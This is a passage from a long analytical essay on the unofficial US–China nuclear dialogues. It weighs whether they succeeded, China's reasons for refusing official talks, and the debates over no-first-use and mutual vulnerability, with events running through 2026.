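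In May 1999, a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads. Yao writes that the American side halted the exchanges in 1998 because of the Cox Report, but the report was not published until the following year. Roberts says only that the program ended amid the committee's allegations. A group of American weapons scientists was in China when the report appeared, so some contact had continued.

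Hu Side, then head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, hosted a dinner for them. He opened it by denouncing the report and the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. He told his guests, "You have seriously and probably permanently damaged the scientific and lab-to-lab exchanges." Wheeler retells the story from *The Nuclear Express*, a book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman. Stillman had made the first visit in 1991.

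He was right about the official program. The Chinese laboratories refused to resume it unless Washington formally acknowledged that it had been beneficial, and by 2011 Washington had not done so. In the Pentagon-funded dialogue, Chinese participants cited the episode as proof that working-level cooperation can backfire when leaders do not trust each other.

The scientists kept meeting anyway, and their informal network outlasted both the laboratory program and the main dialogue. Hu became chairman of the Chinese Scientists Group and worked on the glossary. Sun Xiangli and Wu Jun, who also worked on the glossary, attended the 2020 review workshop.

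Chinese participation also spread well beyond the weapons laboratories. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) opened in 2001. In 2014 Wheeler named nine Chinese organizations as prominent in unofficial nuclear talks and wrote that a growing number of university programs, including those at Tsinghua, Fudan and Peking, were also sending people. The 12 Chinese participants at the 2020 workshop came from eight institutions, including the Communist Party's Central Party School.

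These figures show that the community was spread across many institutions, but not how large it was. Neither Roberts nor Li counts its members, and the best-known figures, for attendance at the Beijing rounds, include the Americans.

### How much of this the dialogue caused

The weapons scientists began their training more than a decade before the first Beijing round, with foreign money and at foreign universities. The dialogue gave them somewhere to use expertise they already had. China also needed such people for its own diplomacy, including the test ban negotiations of 1994 to 1996.

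The case is stronger for the Second Artillery. Li describes how it first sent foreign affairs officials to observe Track 1.5 meetings, and later sent professors who taught strategy at its colleges. The professors began in the back row and moved up to the table, and younger scholars took their old seats. The dialogues also led to exchanges within China, because before each meeting the officers compared positions with experts from other Chinese organizations. The Second Artillery later held its own workshops on nuclear strategy and sent young officers to civilian universities for doctorates.

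Even here, the Pacific Forum–CFISS dialogue deserves only part of the credit. Li writes about Track 1.5 meetings in general, which he traces to the late 1990s, and Yao says the Second Artillery joined the Beijing rounds only in 2009.

China's weapons scientists took part readily in the dialogues, but the Second Artillery's officers did not. Li concluded that expertise explained the difference, because both groups dealt with nuclear secrets and had been under foreign pressure to talk. He expected that as the Second Artillery gained expertise, it would have the confidence to join a high-level dialogue between the US and Chinese militaries "in the near future".

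That did not happen. Eight years later the Rocket Force sent nobody to the last round in Hawaii, and the two governments still had no sustained official nuclear talks. Li's comparison also leaves out another difference between the two groups. Scientists do not command missiles and may simply have had more freedom to talk. Expertise may have been necessary for official talks, but it was clearly not enough. Whether Chinese experts could influence their government at all is a separate question.

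### Who judged the dialogue, and by what standard

All the favorable assessments come from people who were involved. Roberts attended most of the meetings, briefly helped to organize them, and was the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear and missile defense policy from 2009 to 2013. Yao was a regular participant. Santoro was an organizer, and DTRA paid for the review he wrote with Gromoll. Their review calls the dialogue a "win-win", but presents this as the view of Pacific Forum and its partners, who stood to gain if the meetings resumed.

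Anyone can check that the glossary exists and that more Chinese institutions took part, but the claims about trust and understanding rest on the word of people who had given years to the project. That does not make the claims wrong. Outsiders could not attend the closed meetings, and Roberts, like Santoro and Gromoll, is open about what went badly.

Wheeler was less enthusiastic, though his employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, had helped organize the early Beijing rounds. He was studying the narrower question of what the United States could learn about China's nuclear forces from such meetings, and he called their contribution "modest and slow". He still recommended continuing them. Lewis Dunn, a former American ambassador who attended many of the rounds, credits the dialogue with building trust and giving Americans some insight into Chinese thinking, but complains that the participants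 kept returning to the same issues instead of building on what they had agreed at the previous meeting. For example, American and Chinese experts gave parallel briefings on missile defense but never followed them with a joint analysis.

The standard of success is a bigger problem than the choice of judges. Roberts concedes that nobody set clear objectives at the start and that "mutual demystification" was an abstract idea. A project without fixed goals can easily exceed expectations. But Santoro and Gromoll write that the Americans' main objective was to prepare the way for official talks. By that standard the dialogue failed, however much the participants learned.

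At the 2020 workshop, Chinese participants objected to judging the dialogue that way and said that falling short in some respects was no reason for disappointment. They had a point, because the Americans had made their goals more specific as the dialogue went on. But the Chinese had known for years that the Americans wanted official talks.

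## The case that the dialogues failed

The Americans who lost patience with the Pacific Forum–CFISS dialogue could accept that they had learned a good deal from it, but they had wanted official talks and still did not have them after fifteen years. Shortly after the last round, Santoro said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission* (2019) that Chinese officials had "systematically declined" American offers. He had helped organize the dialogue, so he had no reason to understate its results. McKeon and Melamed, in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, describe several administrations' efforts to engage China on nuclear weapons as "mostly without success". The critics also complained that the United States had explained far more than China had.

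### Official talks before 2020

China was putting off official talks before the unofficial dialogue began. In 1997 it agreed to a high-level nuclear dialogue but then showed little interest in holding it. Presidents Bush and Hu made a similar commitment in 2006, and Santoro and Gromoll write that nobody honored it. This slightly overstates the failure, because the two defense ministries did hold one session, a seminar in April 2008.

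Li gave a more generous account in 2011, saying that the two countries had pursued nuclear dialogue at various levels since the late 1980s, including negotiations between governments. He is right if one counts multilateral negotiations such as those on the test ban. But the Americans wanted officials from the two countries to meet regularly about their own arsenals.

The Obama administration made the most persistent attempt to start official talks. Its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, called for high-level talks with both China and Russia, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *China, US Butt Heads Over Nuclear Talks*. Officials gave Beijing a chance to comment while they were preparing the review, but it did not. Washington then decided to brief China in detail on the unclassified version only in an official meeting, partly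 to show that the unofficial channel was not enough. The Chinese declined. According to Santoro and Gromoll, they were no doubt confident of getting the information elsewhere.

Washington had withheld something that China could largely do without, and China managed without it. Washington made a similar choice on a larger scale in 2020, when it gave up the whole dialogue.

The best opportunity came in 2013, after Obama and Xi held a friendly summit at the Sunnylands estate in California. Many Chinese participants told the Americans that they would recommend accepting official nuclear talks, and the organizers were ready to draft an agenda. Beijing still refused, even though a Pacific Forum commentary describes a "proliferation" of official dialogues on other subjects in the same period. According to the commentary, Washington was partly to blame because it needed to clarify its objectives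 and accommodate what Beijing saw as its legitimate security concerns.

In February 2015, Cossa and colleagues subtitled their conference report "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue". A year later, an American participant told the Chinese that patience was "giving way to skepticism".

Chinese participants gave several reasons for the refusal. They did not want nuclear weapons to become the centerpiece of the relationship, as they had been between Washington and Moscow. They expected American officials to press them for details of China's forces, which would make the talks adversarial. They also thought it made no sense to discuss strategic stability when the two arsenals were so unequal. They usually answered that China would talk when conditions were ripe, but they did not explain what those conditions were.

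The Americans had some reason to doubt that any conditions would be enough. Santoro and Gromoll trace how China's terms for joining nuclear arms control changed over the years:

- In 1982, the United States and the Soviet Union had to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half.
- In 1988, they had to make further "drastic reductions".
- In 1995, they had to go "far beyond" the cuts then under discussion, give up tactical nuclear weapons and missile defenses, and join a no-first-use pledge.
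- After that, China said only that conditions had to be ripe.

Britain and France reduced their arsenals without setting such terms. By 2019 the United States and Russia had also cut theirs by far more than half, to about 6,185 and 6,500 warheads by Santoro's figures. But they had not met the rest of the 1982 terms, and the American arsenal was still more than twenty times the size of China's, which he put at about 290.

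China's refusal to negotiate arms limits was easier to defend than its refusal to hold official talks on doctrine and crises. China had 290 warheads and the United States had 6,185, so China had an obvious reason to reject limits that the United States proposed. Official talks on doctrine or crises would not have limited China's weapons, and Chinese experts were already discussing these subjects in the unofficial dialogues twice a year.

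### A substitute for official talks

After many American requests for official talks, the Chinese participants began to say that such talks were unnecessary because the two countries already had a regular and successful Track 1.5 dialogue. The Americans disagreed strongly and warned that this reasoning could end the dialogue.

The critics therefore considered the dialogue counterproductive. China wanted to hear American policy explained, to air its complaints about missile defense, and to get some sign that Washington accepted mutual vulnerability. It could pursue all three at unofficial meetings without committing itself to anything, whereas in official talks it would have faced questions about its own forces. By paying for the dialogue, the United States may have made it easier for Beijing to refuse the official talks Washington wanted.

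The success of the Track 1.5 dialogue could have led China to refuse official talks, but the timing is evidence against this. China had put off official talks in the 1990s, when it had no such dialogue to cite, and it gave other reasons for refusing during the dialogue's early years. If China cited the dialogue's success only after repeated American requests, that success was probably a convenient argument rather than the cause of the refusal.

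Several Chinese participants also came to favor official talks. One told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us", meaning China's experts. Defenders of the dialogue can reasonably say that it persuaded these participants and that China's leaders ignored them. Critics can reply that a channel that leaders ignore will not prepare the way for official talks, whoever is at fault.

Critics cannot easily argue both that China's leaders ignored the dialogue and that they relied on it to avoid official talks. If the leaders ignored it, ending it would mainly hurt the Chinese experts who agreed with the Americans.

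### Who explained more

The exchange of information was most unequal on missile defense. Santoro and Gromoll call that discussion "more of a US monologue than a dialogue". Chinese participants questioned the American presenters closely and asked for more technical detail. When asked about China's own missile defense program, they said it was mainly about keeping up with the technology. They would not say how large China's arsenal was or would be in ten or fifteen years. Santoro told the commission that Chinese officials had also refused to say how many weapons would be "enough", although the Americans had invited them to in unofficial meetings.

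The dialogue gave the Chinese more than its defenders acknowledge when they reply that most of this was already public. A Chinese officer could read the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review in Beijing, but at the dialogue he could also ask people who knew the policy well, some of them serving officials, why the United States wanted low-yield nuclear weapons. Many in China took the plan for these weapons as a sign that Washington was more willing to use them. Santoro and Gromoll themselves thought it was of "paramount importance" to explain the reasoning behind the review.

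But the Americans wanted China to have that explanation, so that Beijing would not wrongly conclude that the United States was preparing to use nuclear weapons early in a war. An unequal exchange can benefit the side that explains more, if the other side believes it. The critics have a stronger case on this point, because Roberts found that the Chinese widely dismissed American assurances. On missile defense, the United States was giving explanations that did not reassure anyone and getting very little back.

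That is a good reason to change the agenda or insist on a Chinese presentation for every American one, but a weaker reason to end the meetings as a form of pressure. If most of the information was public, the United States lost little by sharing it and had little to gain by withholding it.

### After the dialogue ended

In July 2020, four months after the dialogue ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman again rejected nuclear arms control negotiations with the United States and Russia. This suggests that the dialogue had not been Beijing's reason for refusing official talks. McKeon and Melamed write that the Trump administration had focused on bringing China into these three-way negotiations. The Cipher Brief's *What the Chinese Think They Know About US Nuclear Strategy* lists frustration over China's refusal to join them among the reasons DTRA ended the dialogue.

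Washington was therefore asking for more than the talks it had sought for years. It now wanted China to negotiate alongside two countries with much larger arsenals. Vaddi, in *An Emerging China-Russia Axis?* (2019), had warned that it was "naïve" to expect a US–China arms control relationship overnight, since the detailed US–Soviet treaties grew out of many years of negotiation. He recommended a bilateral dialogue that the two governments would continue regardless of the state of their wider relationship.

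China rejected American requests to discuss strategic stability again in 2022. The two governments held arms control talks in Washington in November 2023, three years and eight months after DTRA ended the dialogue. Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart led the American side, and Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese side. The South China Morning Post's *US and China hold nuclear arms control talks in Washington* describes the talks as the first of their kind since 2019, when the unofficial dialogue was still meeting.

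Both governments were then trying to improve relations before a meeting between Biden and Xi, and had just held consultations on maritime issues, policy planning and even disability rights. That effort explains the timing better than a delayed reaction to the loss of the Track 1.5 dialogue does. Expectations were low, and Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, predicted a general discussion with little substance on future measures.

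China suspended the official talks in July 2024, before a second round could take place, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Such sales had also angered Chinese participants in the unofficial dialogue, but Santoro and Gromoll write that those meetings usually went ahead without much delay. For most of its life, the unofficial channel survived a kind of dispute that ended the official one after a single meeting. The United States has also broken off official talks over a dispute, suspending its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

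There is little evidence that ending the dialogue brought official talks closer. Supporters of the decision could argue that the pandemic and the collapse in relations made it a poor test, and they would be partly right. But China's stated objections in 2020 were the same as before. It later agreed to meet as part of a wider thaw and then stopped over Taiwan, and neither choice had any visible connection to DTRA's decision to end the dialogue.

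### Renewed contact in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. That month American officials arranged to meet a Russian delegation in Geneva one day and a Chinese delegation the next. A senior State Department official presented the meetings as steps toward a multilateral treaty, according to Reuters (2026). But China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had already said his country would not join negotiations with Washington and Moscow at that stage. He also denied a new American accusation that China had conducted a secret nuclear test in June 2020.

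Working-level contacts continued through the year. CNN reported in October that they had taken place mostly on the sidelines of meetings of the five recognized nuclear powers, and that officials had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes these five-power meetings as infrequent and informal. The five met again in New York in October, and in the same week an American official repeated the accusation about the 2020 test in a public presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational".

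Trump raised three-way arms control with Xi in person in September. Xi answered that the American and Russian arsenals were larger than China's, and his foreign ministry said in October that it would be unfair, unreasonable and unrealistic to ask China to join such talks at this stage. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in early November, and according to the American account, they agreed that talks between leaders were important for goals including denuclearization. Vesti.bg's *САЩ и Китай обсъдиха възможна среща на Тръмп, Си и Путин* (2026) notes that the Chinese account did not mention denuclearization.

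On November 19, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for a little over an hour. In the last of four points in their joint declaration, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), gives no date for the dialogue, lists no participants, and does not mention limits on any arsenal. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Xi separately proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three countries to communicate in a crisis.

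China showed two small signs of movement. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would take part in arms control. Trump also told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his. If the United States has about 5,000 warheads and China about 600, that cut would reduce the ratio from roughly 8:1 to 5:1. A specific number would be a real change from "when conditions are ripe". But this is only Trump's account of the conversation, and Kang writes that China still insists on large cuts first.

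Unofficial meetings had also resumed, which makes it harder to argue that they hinder official ones. Ten days before the Shenzhen summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, began the third round of a dialogue in Beijing on preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. According to NTI, the participants worked on principles for safety reviews each country could carry out on its own weapons.

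American and Chinese presidents have committed to nuclear talks at least three times, in 1997, in 2006 and in the Shenzhen declaration. The 1997 and 2006 commitments together produced at most one meeting.

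## The Chinese case against the American approach

Chinese analysts put much of the blame for the lack of official nuclear talks on the way Washington sought them, while Americans usually blame Beijing. The analysts argue that the Americans tried to build trust in the wrong order, used an arms control model from a different rivalry, and ignored what China told them. They still see value in the unofficial meetings, and Yao and Li both wanted more of them.

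### Trust from the top down

In the early rounds of the Pacific Forum–CFISS dialogue, the Americans argued for small cooperative measures at the working level. By Roberts's account, they expected the resulting confidence to spread upward and eventually improve political relations. The Chinese answered that confidence has to start with leaders and that working-level cooperation without it could do harm. They cited the laboratory exchanges that ended with the Cox Report as proof.

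Li adds to this history in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, written after the Trump administration announced its Golden Dome missile defense. In the early 1990s, China showed American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and its test site. The United States had indicated it would host Chinese scientists at its test site in Nevada, but then refused. Li writes that Chinese organizers have worried ever since that Washington might obstruct its half of a bargain. In 2001, the George W. Bush administration also asked to remove strategic stability from the agenda of the Monterey conferences. The American sanctions of 2018, which included visa bans, applied to a Chinese military department whose units supplied experts for the dialogues.

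Chinese officials have drawn a rule from this experience. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), they say increasingly clearly that the two countries must stabilize their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. In *Talk, Talk, Talk*, Zhu (2024), who directs American studies at the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, calls it "unimaginable" for the two governments to start talks on strategic stability at a time of serious tension.

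Dunn, who was critical of what the dialogue had achieved, accepts much of the Chinese case. In his chapter of Roberts's volume, he calls a vision shared by the two leaders the "most critical starting point", because it would direct both bureaucracies. The Cold War case also supports this view, since the seismic stations near the Soviet test site depended heavily on Gorbachev.

But agreement between leaders has not been enough either. Beijing refused official talks even after the friendly Sunnylands summit of 2013. In November 2021, Biden and Xi discussed nuclear issues, and the White House said they would "look to begin to carry forward discussion on strategic stability". Nearly three years later, Carnegie found little progress. In 2026, Xi announced that the two countries had adopted "strategic stability" as the framework for their relationship for three years. One interpretation, from an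 article in the American defense publication War on the Rocks, is that the framework is a way for China to avoid a confrontation while it keeps gaining ground.

The Chinese rule also has a drawback that its defenders rarely discuss. If the two countries can talk about nuclear danger only when relations are good, they will not be talking when the danger is greatest.

A possible compromise is to work on general principles. The Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* recommends asking Beijing to endorse broad principles for managing security problems together, rather than specific arms control proposals. Pacific Forum expects Beijing to reject limits on its weapons but thinks it may accept a dialogue on crisis management that starts by defining "basic principles".

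### A model made for two superpowers

Americans often ask Chinese experts why Beijing will not accept measures that Moscow accepted during the Cold War. In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), Wu, a professor at Tsinghua University, answers that the question wrongly treats the US–Soviet experience as universal. Washington and Moscow each feared that the other was about to strike, and each knew that this fear could start a war, so they set up hotlines and warned each other of missile launches. China was much weaker and had faced American nuclear threats during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and a Soviet threat in 1969. It wanted to be able to retaliate before it tried to reassure other countries.

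Negotiations over nuclear testing made China more suspicious. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to bring China into a treaty restricting tests, a year before China first tested a weapon. China signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, after 45 tests of its own and 1,050 by the United States. As Wu tells it, the Chinese concluded that the superpowers finish their own work and then write rules for everyone else. Many Chinese strategists still see American calls for arms control as a trap to lock in American superiority, according to a study of their writings summarized in War on the Rocks.

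In his chapter of Roberts's volume, Li argues that more than half of the US–Soviet arms race was a contest for world leadership rather than security, which is why both countries cared so much about having equal numbers of weapons. He says China does not seek that role and therefore does not need parity. He proposes "asymmetrical strategic stability", in which the United States would assure China that it does not intend to undermine China's ability to retaliate. In return, China would assure the United States that it does not intend to match the size of the American arsenal.

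Chinese experts also believed that Washington had helped defeat the Soviet Union by drawing it into an arms race. Pugwash's *The Sino-US Nuclear Strategic Relationship and International Security* reports that, at a meeting in Shanghai in December 2019, they said China did not want to fall "into a trap of competition". Five months later Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy, seemed to confirm their suspicion. "We know how to win these races," he said, adding that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion".

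However, a country can join an arms race while denying that it is in one. Roberts warned in 2020 that each side was increasingly designing its forces around the other's, and that an arms race might already have begun. The argument about unequal strength also applies to some measures much better than others. A weaker country has good reason to reject equal limits or full disclosure, but it loses little by warning a stronger one about a test launch.

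Wu partly agrees. He writes that China needs to stop treating arms control mainly as a way to restrain China and give more weight to preventing a war that neither side wants. But he doubts that Chinese strategists will do this until they believe their forces can survive a first strike, and he thinks American pressure makes them less willing. Li warned in 2011 that pushing China faster than it was ready to move could make matters worse.

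Washington has not taken this advice. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told senators that China had refused talks on reductions. He added, "We continue to apply pressure" (Report, *China refuses nuclear arms dialogue with US, says Thomas DiNanno*, 2026). Wu is right that public pressure achieved nothing in 2020, but patience had not worked either. By 2013 the Obama administration had been waiting two years for an answer to its invitation.

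### Counting rules

Li's most specific complaint is about the Trump administration's demand that China join talks with Russia on New START. An arms treaty needs rules for which weapons it covers and how to count them. Li wrote in 2020 that New START's counting rules could not apply to China's force and that American experts had not agreed on any others. When journalists asked Billingslea that August what a wider agreement would cover, he said he could not go into the details.

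Li does not explain the mismatch, but the treaty's limits show some of it. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) gives them as 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers for each country. China had roughly 300 warheads in 2020, so it could have accepted the warhead limit and still increased its arsenal fivefold. A freeze would have constrained China, but it would also have made the American lead permanent. The treaty also did not cover intermediate-range missiles, although Roberts writes that China had rapidly deployed more than 1,000 of them, drawing the attention of American policymakers.

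Li was also puzzled that the Americans had changed their minds. As he remembers it, American experts had once wanted to keep China out of such negotiations because taking part would raise its nuclear status. Nobody had explained to the Chinese why the American view had changed.

Two Chinese authors say that Beijing made offers of its own. According to Zhu, Chinese officers at military talks in 2017 proposed a dialogue on strategic stability that would include politics, the economy, science and technology, but the Americans rejected this in favor of a narrower agenda. Zhang, who represented CFISS at the 2020 workshop, writes in *How to Make Nuclear Dialogue Happen* (2024) that when Washington demanded three-way negotiations in 2019, Beijing said it was willing to consider a bilateral dialogue on strategic security and arms control instead. He says Washington did not respond positively.

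Roberts mentions neither offer, though he reports senior Chinese experts saying in September 2020 that Beijing was newly willing to talk "on any topic". If Zhu and Zhang are right, China refused the official talks that the United States wanted, but the United States also turned down talks that China proposed. Washington had reason to worry that Beijing would use a very broad agenda to avoid discussing its missiles, but it could have tested this by accepting.

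Roberts concedes the main point about arms control, writing that the United States never defined an approach that might have attracted China. The complaint about counting rules is much weaker for the official talks of November 2023, where the Americans proposed better crisis communications, advance notice of missile tests and steps to lower tensions in space. None of these involved counting warheads. A State Department spokesperson told Hammer that China had declined a second meeting and given no substantive response (*China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*, 2024). The Chinese embassy answered that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts, but the American proposals had not asked China to cut anything.

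### What Washington did with Chinese advice

The Chinese experts spent fifteen years explaining their concerns, and American policy did not change in response. Li argues in the Brookings essay that this is because the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues often favor strategic stability but cannot stop their government from building weapons that undermine it. He writes that China therefore sees a stronger deterrent as necessary. American participants made much the same complaint about Chinese experts and their leaders.

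Roberts largely agrees with Li about the United States. He had already conceded that American policy was not adaptive, and he gives examples:

- Washington did not revise its assurances about missile defense after learning that the Chinese found them unconvincing.
- It did not say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability.
- It seemed, if anything, to be losing interest in assuring China at all.

He adds that American thinking about China was often underdeveloped, because Russia dominated nuclear policy and North Korea dominated missile defense policy.

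A separate unofficial dialogue on cyberattacks had a similar result. Its participants warned that such attacks could affect nuclear weapons systems, but Jiang (2026) writes that the warning had no effect on policy between the two countries.

Yao's account is a partial exception. She found the Obama administration's attention to Chinese concerns encouraging, but she attributes that attention to Obama's own goals rather than to the dialogue.

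Some American officials were reluctant to acknowledge mutual vulnerability because they feared that Communist Party leaders would take it as appeasement and run greater risks in a crisis. Li recognizes this as the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that countries that feel safe from nuclear attack may be more willing to fight a conventional war. Perkovich (2022), an American nuclear expert at Carnegie, thinks Washington should make the acknowledgment anyway, as a fact and a sign of goodwill. Doing so would usefully test the Chinese argument, because if Beijing still refused to talk, it would have lost one of its main complaints. Wu was still asking for the acknowledgment in 2025.

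### Arms sales to Taiwan

According to Yao, the two defense ministries postponed their second nuclear seminar in 2008 because an American arms sale to Taiwan had led to a general suspension of military exchanges. Zhang writes that all dialogue stopped again in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Chinese analysts consider Taiwan the most likely cause of a war between the two countries, and they see a contradiction in Washington asking China to help reduce the risk of nuclear war while arming the island.

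Santoro replies that arms sales "never impeded substantive work" in the middle years of the unofficial dialogue, so the participants could evidently keep the sales separate from the nuclear discussions. A likely war over Taiwan is also a reason to discuss nuclear risk without delay. Washington and Moscow signed the missile defense treaty during the Vietnam War, even though Millionshchikov had thought the war would rule out an agreement.

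The comparison is imperfect, because Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and Moscow made no such claim to Vietnam. US arms sales to Taiwan explain why China broke off official talks in 2008 and 2024, but not why it refused them after Sunnylands, when relations were good.

### Liu Chong on the 2024 meeting

Liu Chong heads the security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank. He took part in the Shanghai meeting of March 2024 and wrote about it that September in the Chinese magazine *World Affairs*. An English translation appears in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. He thought the consensus the two sides had reached before the pandemic was weakening and that they now disagreed more about basic facts.

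His main example is mutual vulnerability. He writes that in earlier meetings, American scholars had said the United States could accept being vulnerable to China but would not declare it openly. In Shanghai, a well-known American scholar drew a new distinction, saying that the United States could accept retaliation with a few Chinese warheads but not an "existential threat" from dozens or hundreds.

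In the example of countries A and B, A's first strike destroys nine in ten of B's missiles, leaving B with two if it started with 20 and 100 if it started with 1,000. The American scholar was willing to accept A's vulnerability to two missiles. But A's missile defense can stop five, so B could not retaliate if it started with 20. The Chinese side may therefore not see A as vulnerable at all.

Liu also argues that a larger Chinese force would make the relationship more stable, because it would give Washington less reason to strike first without making China more likely to do so. He asks whether the United States, if it still objects, plans to use nuclear threats against China in a crisis. He says the Americans confuse stability with keeping the present balance of power.

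His logic about a first strike is sound, but Americans can object to a larger Chinese force without wanting to strike first. They may fear that China would feel freer to attack Taiwan, or that its arsenal would keep growing long after it could retaliate reliably. Li's proposal would address the second fear by having China promise not to seek parity, but Liu mentions no limit. China's arsenal may also have changed more than American views had. Americans who accepted vulnerability to a small force had not necessarily agreed to accept vulnerability to a force of any size.

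Liu's clearest evidence comes from the remarks of one unnamed scholar, and he does not mention the discussion of using nuclear weapons over Taiwan that Santoro described to Reuters. Still, he agrees with the Americans that new technologies could speed up a crisis and make it harder to manage.

Liu also disagrees with Wu about the Cold War. He thinks Washington and Moscow could not have signed their arms treaties without a shared theory of strategic stability, and he wants Chinese and American scholars to develop a shared framework too. Doty asked for much the same thing in Moscow in 1967.

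### Chinese critics who wanted official talks

Many of these critics favored official talks. Yao writes that the two groups had come to agree, among other things, on the need for official talks on nuclear weapons, cyber and space. Roberts had the impression that China's experts all advised their leaders to accept Obama's invitation, some because they wanted to reduce nuclear risks and others because they wanted another place to condemn American weapons programs.

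Zhang argued in January 2024 that conditions for official talks were ripening. He wanted the foreign and defense ministries of both countries to take part, and suggested resuming the unofficial dialogues first so that experts could work out an agenda. China suspended official arms control talks six months later. At the 2019 Shanghai meeting, a Chinese participant had said that more nuclear transparency would be important for China but was a separate matter from joining arms control negotiations.

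Zhu was more cautious, partly because China has almost no experience of official talks on strategic stability. After recent reforms and personnel changes in the military, the officials responsible for the subject also lack a deep understanding of its basic concepts. Zhu thinks they need more unofficial meetings to learn from. Li had described a similar shortage of expertise in 2011 but thought the officers were quickly overcoming it.

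## No-first-use: a term of agreement or a reason to refuse?

In almost every round of the Pacific Forum–CFISS dialogue, Chinese participants looked for some sign that the United States would not try to take away China's ability to retaliate. They asked for an American no-first-use pledge to match China's own and an acknowledgment of mutual vulnerability. Santoro and Gromoll write that the Chinese presented both, along with deep cuts in American forces, as prerequisites for joining arms control negotiations.

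The no-first-use pledge would restrict only what the United States does in a war. Accepting mutual vulnerability would also affect what the United States builds, because in practice it would have to limit its missile defenses and any other weapons that could prevent Chinese retaliation.

### Why China wanted the statements first

Put together from what participants said over the years, the Chinese argument runs as follows:

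1. China's arsenal is small, so it deters an attack only if some of its missiles would survive one.
2. The United States could destroy most of them with nuclear and precise conventional weapons, and use missile defenses against the rest.
3. Washington keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first and will not say that it accepts Chinese retaliation. It may therefore be seeking what the Chinese called "absolute security", meaning American safety at everyone else's expense.
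4. Arms control would cap China's force and open it to inspection, which could make a first strike easier.
5. The United States should therefore renounce first use and accept mutual vulnerability before China accepts any limits.

The weakness of a no-first-use pledge is that it does not change what the United States is able to do. In the example of countries A and B, A can still destroy 18 of B's 20 missiles the day after it makes the pledge. B is safer only if A also changes its forces. Santoro and Gromoll write that forces suited to the statements would presumably have followed, but that the participants never discussed the details.

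Chinese analysts have another reason to care about the policy. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao 2026) explains that they judge how aggressive a nuclear strategy is by whether a country would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. An American pledge would rule out nuclear use against a Chinese conventional attack, and Santoro and Gromoll suspect that this was the main purpose of the request. The pledge would protect China's army and navy as well as its missiles, so China could fight a conventional war over Taiwan, or against Japan, without fearing American nuclear use.

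The two groups were closer on mutual vulnerability than their governments were. Senior Americans readily told the Chinese that it was already an "objective fact", but said that no president could announce it to Congress, the public and allies such as Japan, and that "strategic stability with China" was as far as Washington could go. The Chinese seemed partly satisfied with this phrase, which they could read as tacit acceptance, though they still expected an explicit statement one day.

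Then the Trump administration dropped the phrase. This supports the Chinese case for something more formal, because the tacit assurance lasted only until the next administration. But a formal statement would not have been permanent either, since the United States withdrew even from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which was legally binding.

### Can a promise be worth anything?

The Americans told the Chinese that no-first-use was a good policy for China, and certainly better than a plan for limited first use. But they gave the pledge little weight, because nobody can verify a promise about a future decision and they did not think it necessarily determined how China would build or use its forces. Yao adds that they complained about the lack of detail on how the pledge worked in practice, which left China's leaders room to interpret it.

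She answers that the pledge shapes and limits China's force, including how many weapons it has, which ones it develops, and how it deploys and maintains them. A country that intends to fire second does not need the large, accurate arsenal required to disarm an opponent. It can spend its money on hiding and protecting its missiles, and train its troops to survive an attack before they fire. Outsiders can observe some of this, though not the intention behind it.

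Roberts largely agreed about the force China had built by 2020. Striking another major nuclear power first would have been very dangerous for China, because its few remaining weapons would have been highly vulnerable to retaliation. But he also saw that force becoming more capable of limited nuclear use. Yao's answer depends on China's weapons matching its pledge, so it gets weaker as the arsenal grows. It also implies that an American pledge would mean little unless the United States reshaped its much larger arsenal.

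Santoro and Gromoll also call the Chinese reasoning "muddled". They argue that China should not need a retaliatory force if the United States strictly kept a no-first-use pledge. This goes too far, because a promise can make an attack less likely without ruling it out. A country can reasonably want both the promise and the means to retaliate if the other side breaks it. American participants similarly wanted verification in treaties with Moscow, however much they trusted the other side.

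A more convincing objection to a no-first-use pledge is the question of why Beijing would rely on a promise if it thinks American intentions can change. In the discussions of missile defense, the Chinese dismissed American assurances on that ground. They said that their military leaders put capability ahead of intent, and a no-first-use pledge is a statement of intent. The Americans were no more consistent, since they offered China verbal assurances about missile defense and then told it that a verbal pledge on first use had little value.

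### Japan and South Korea

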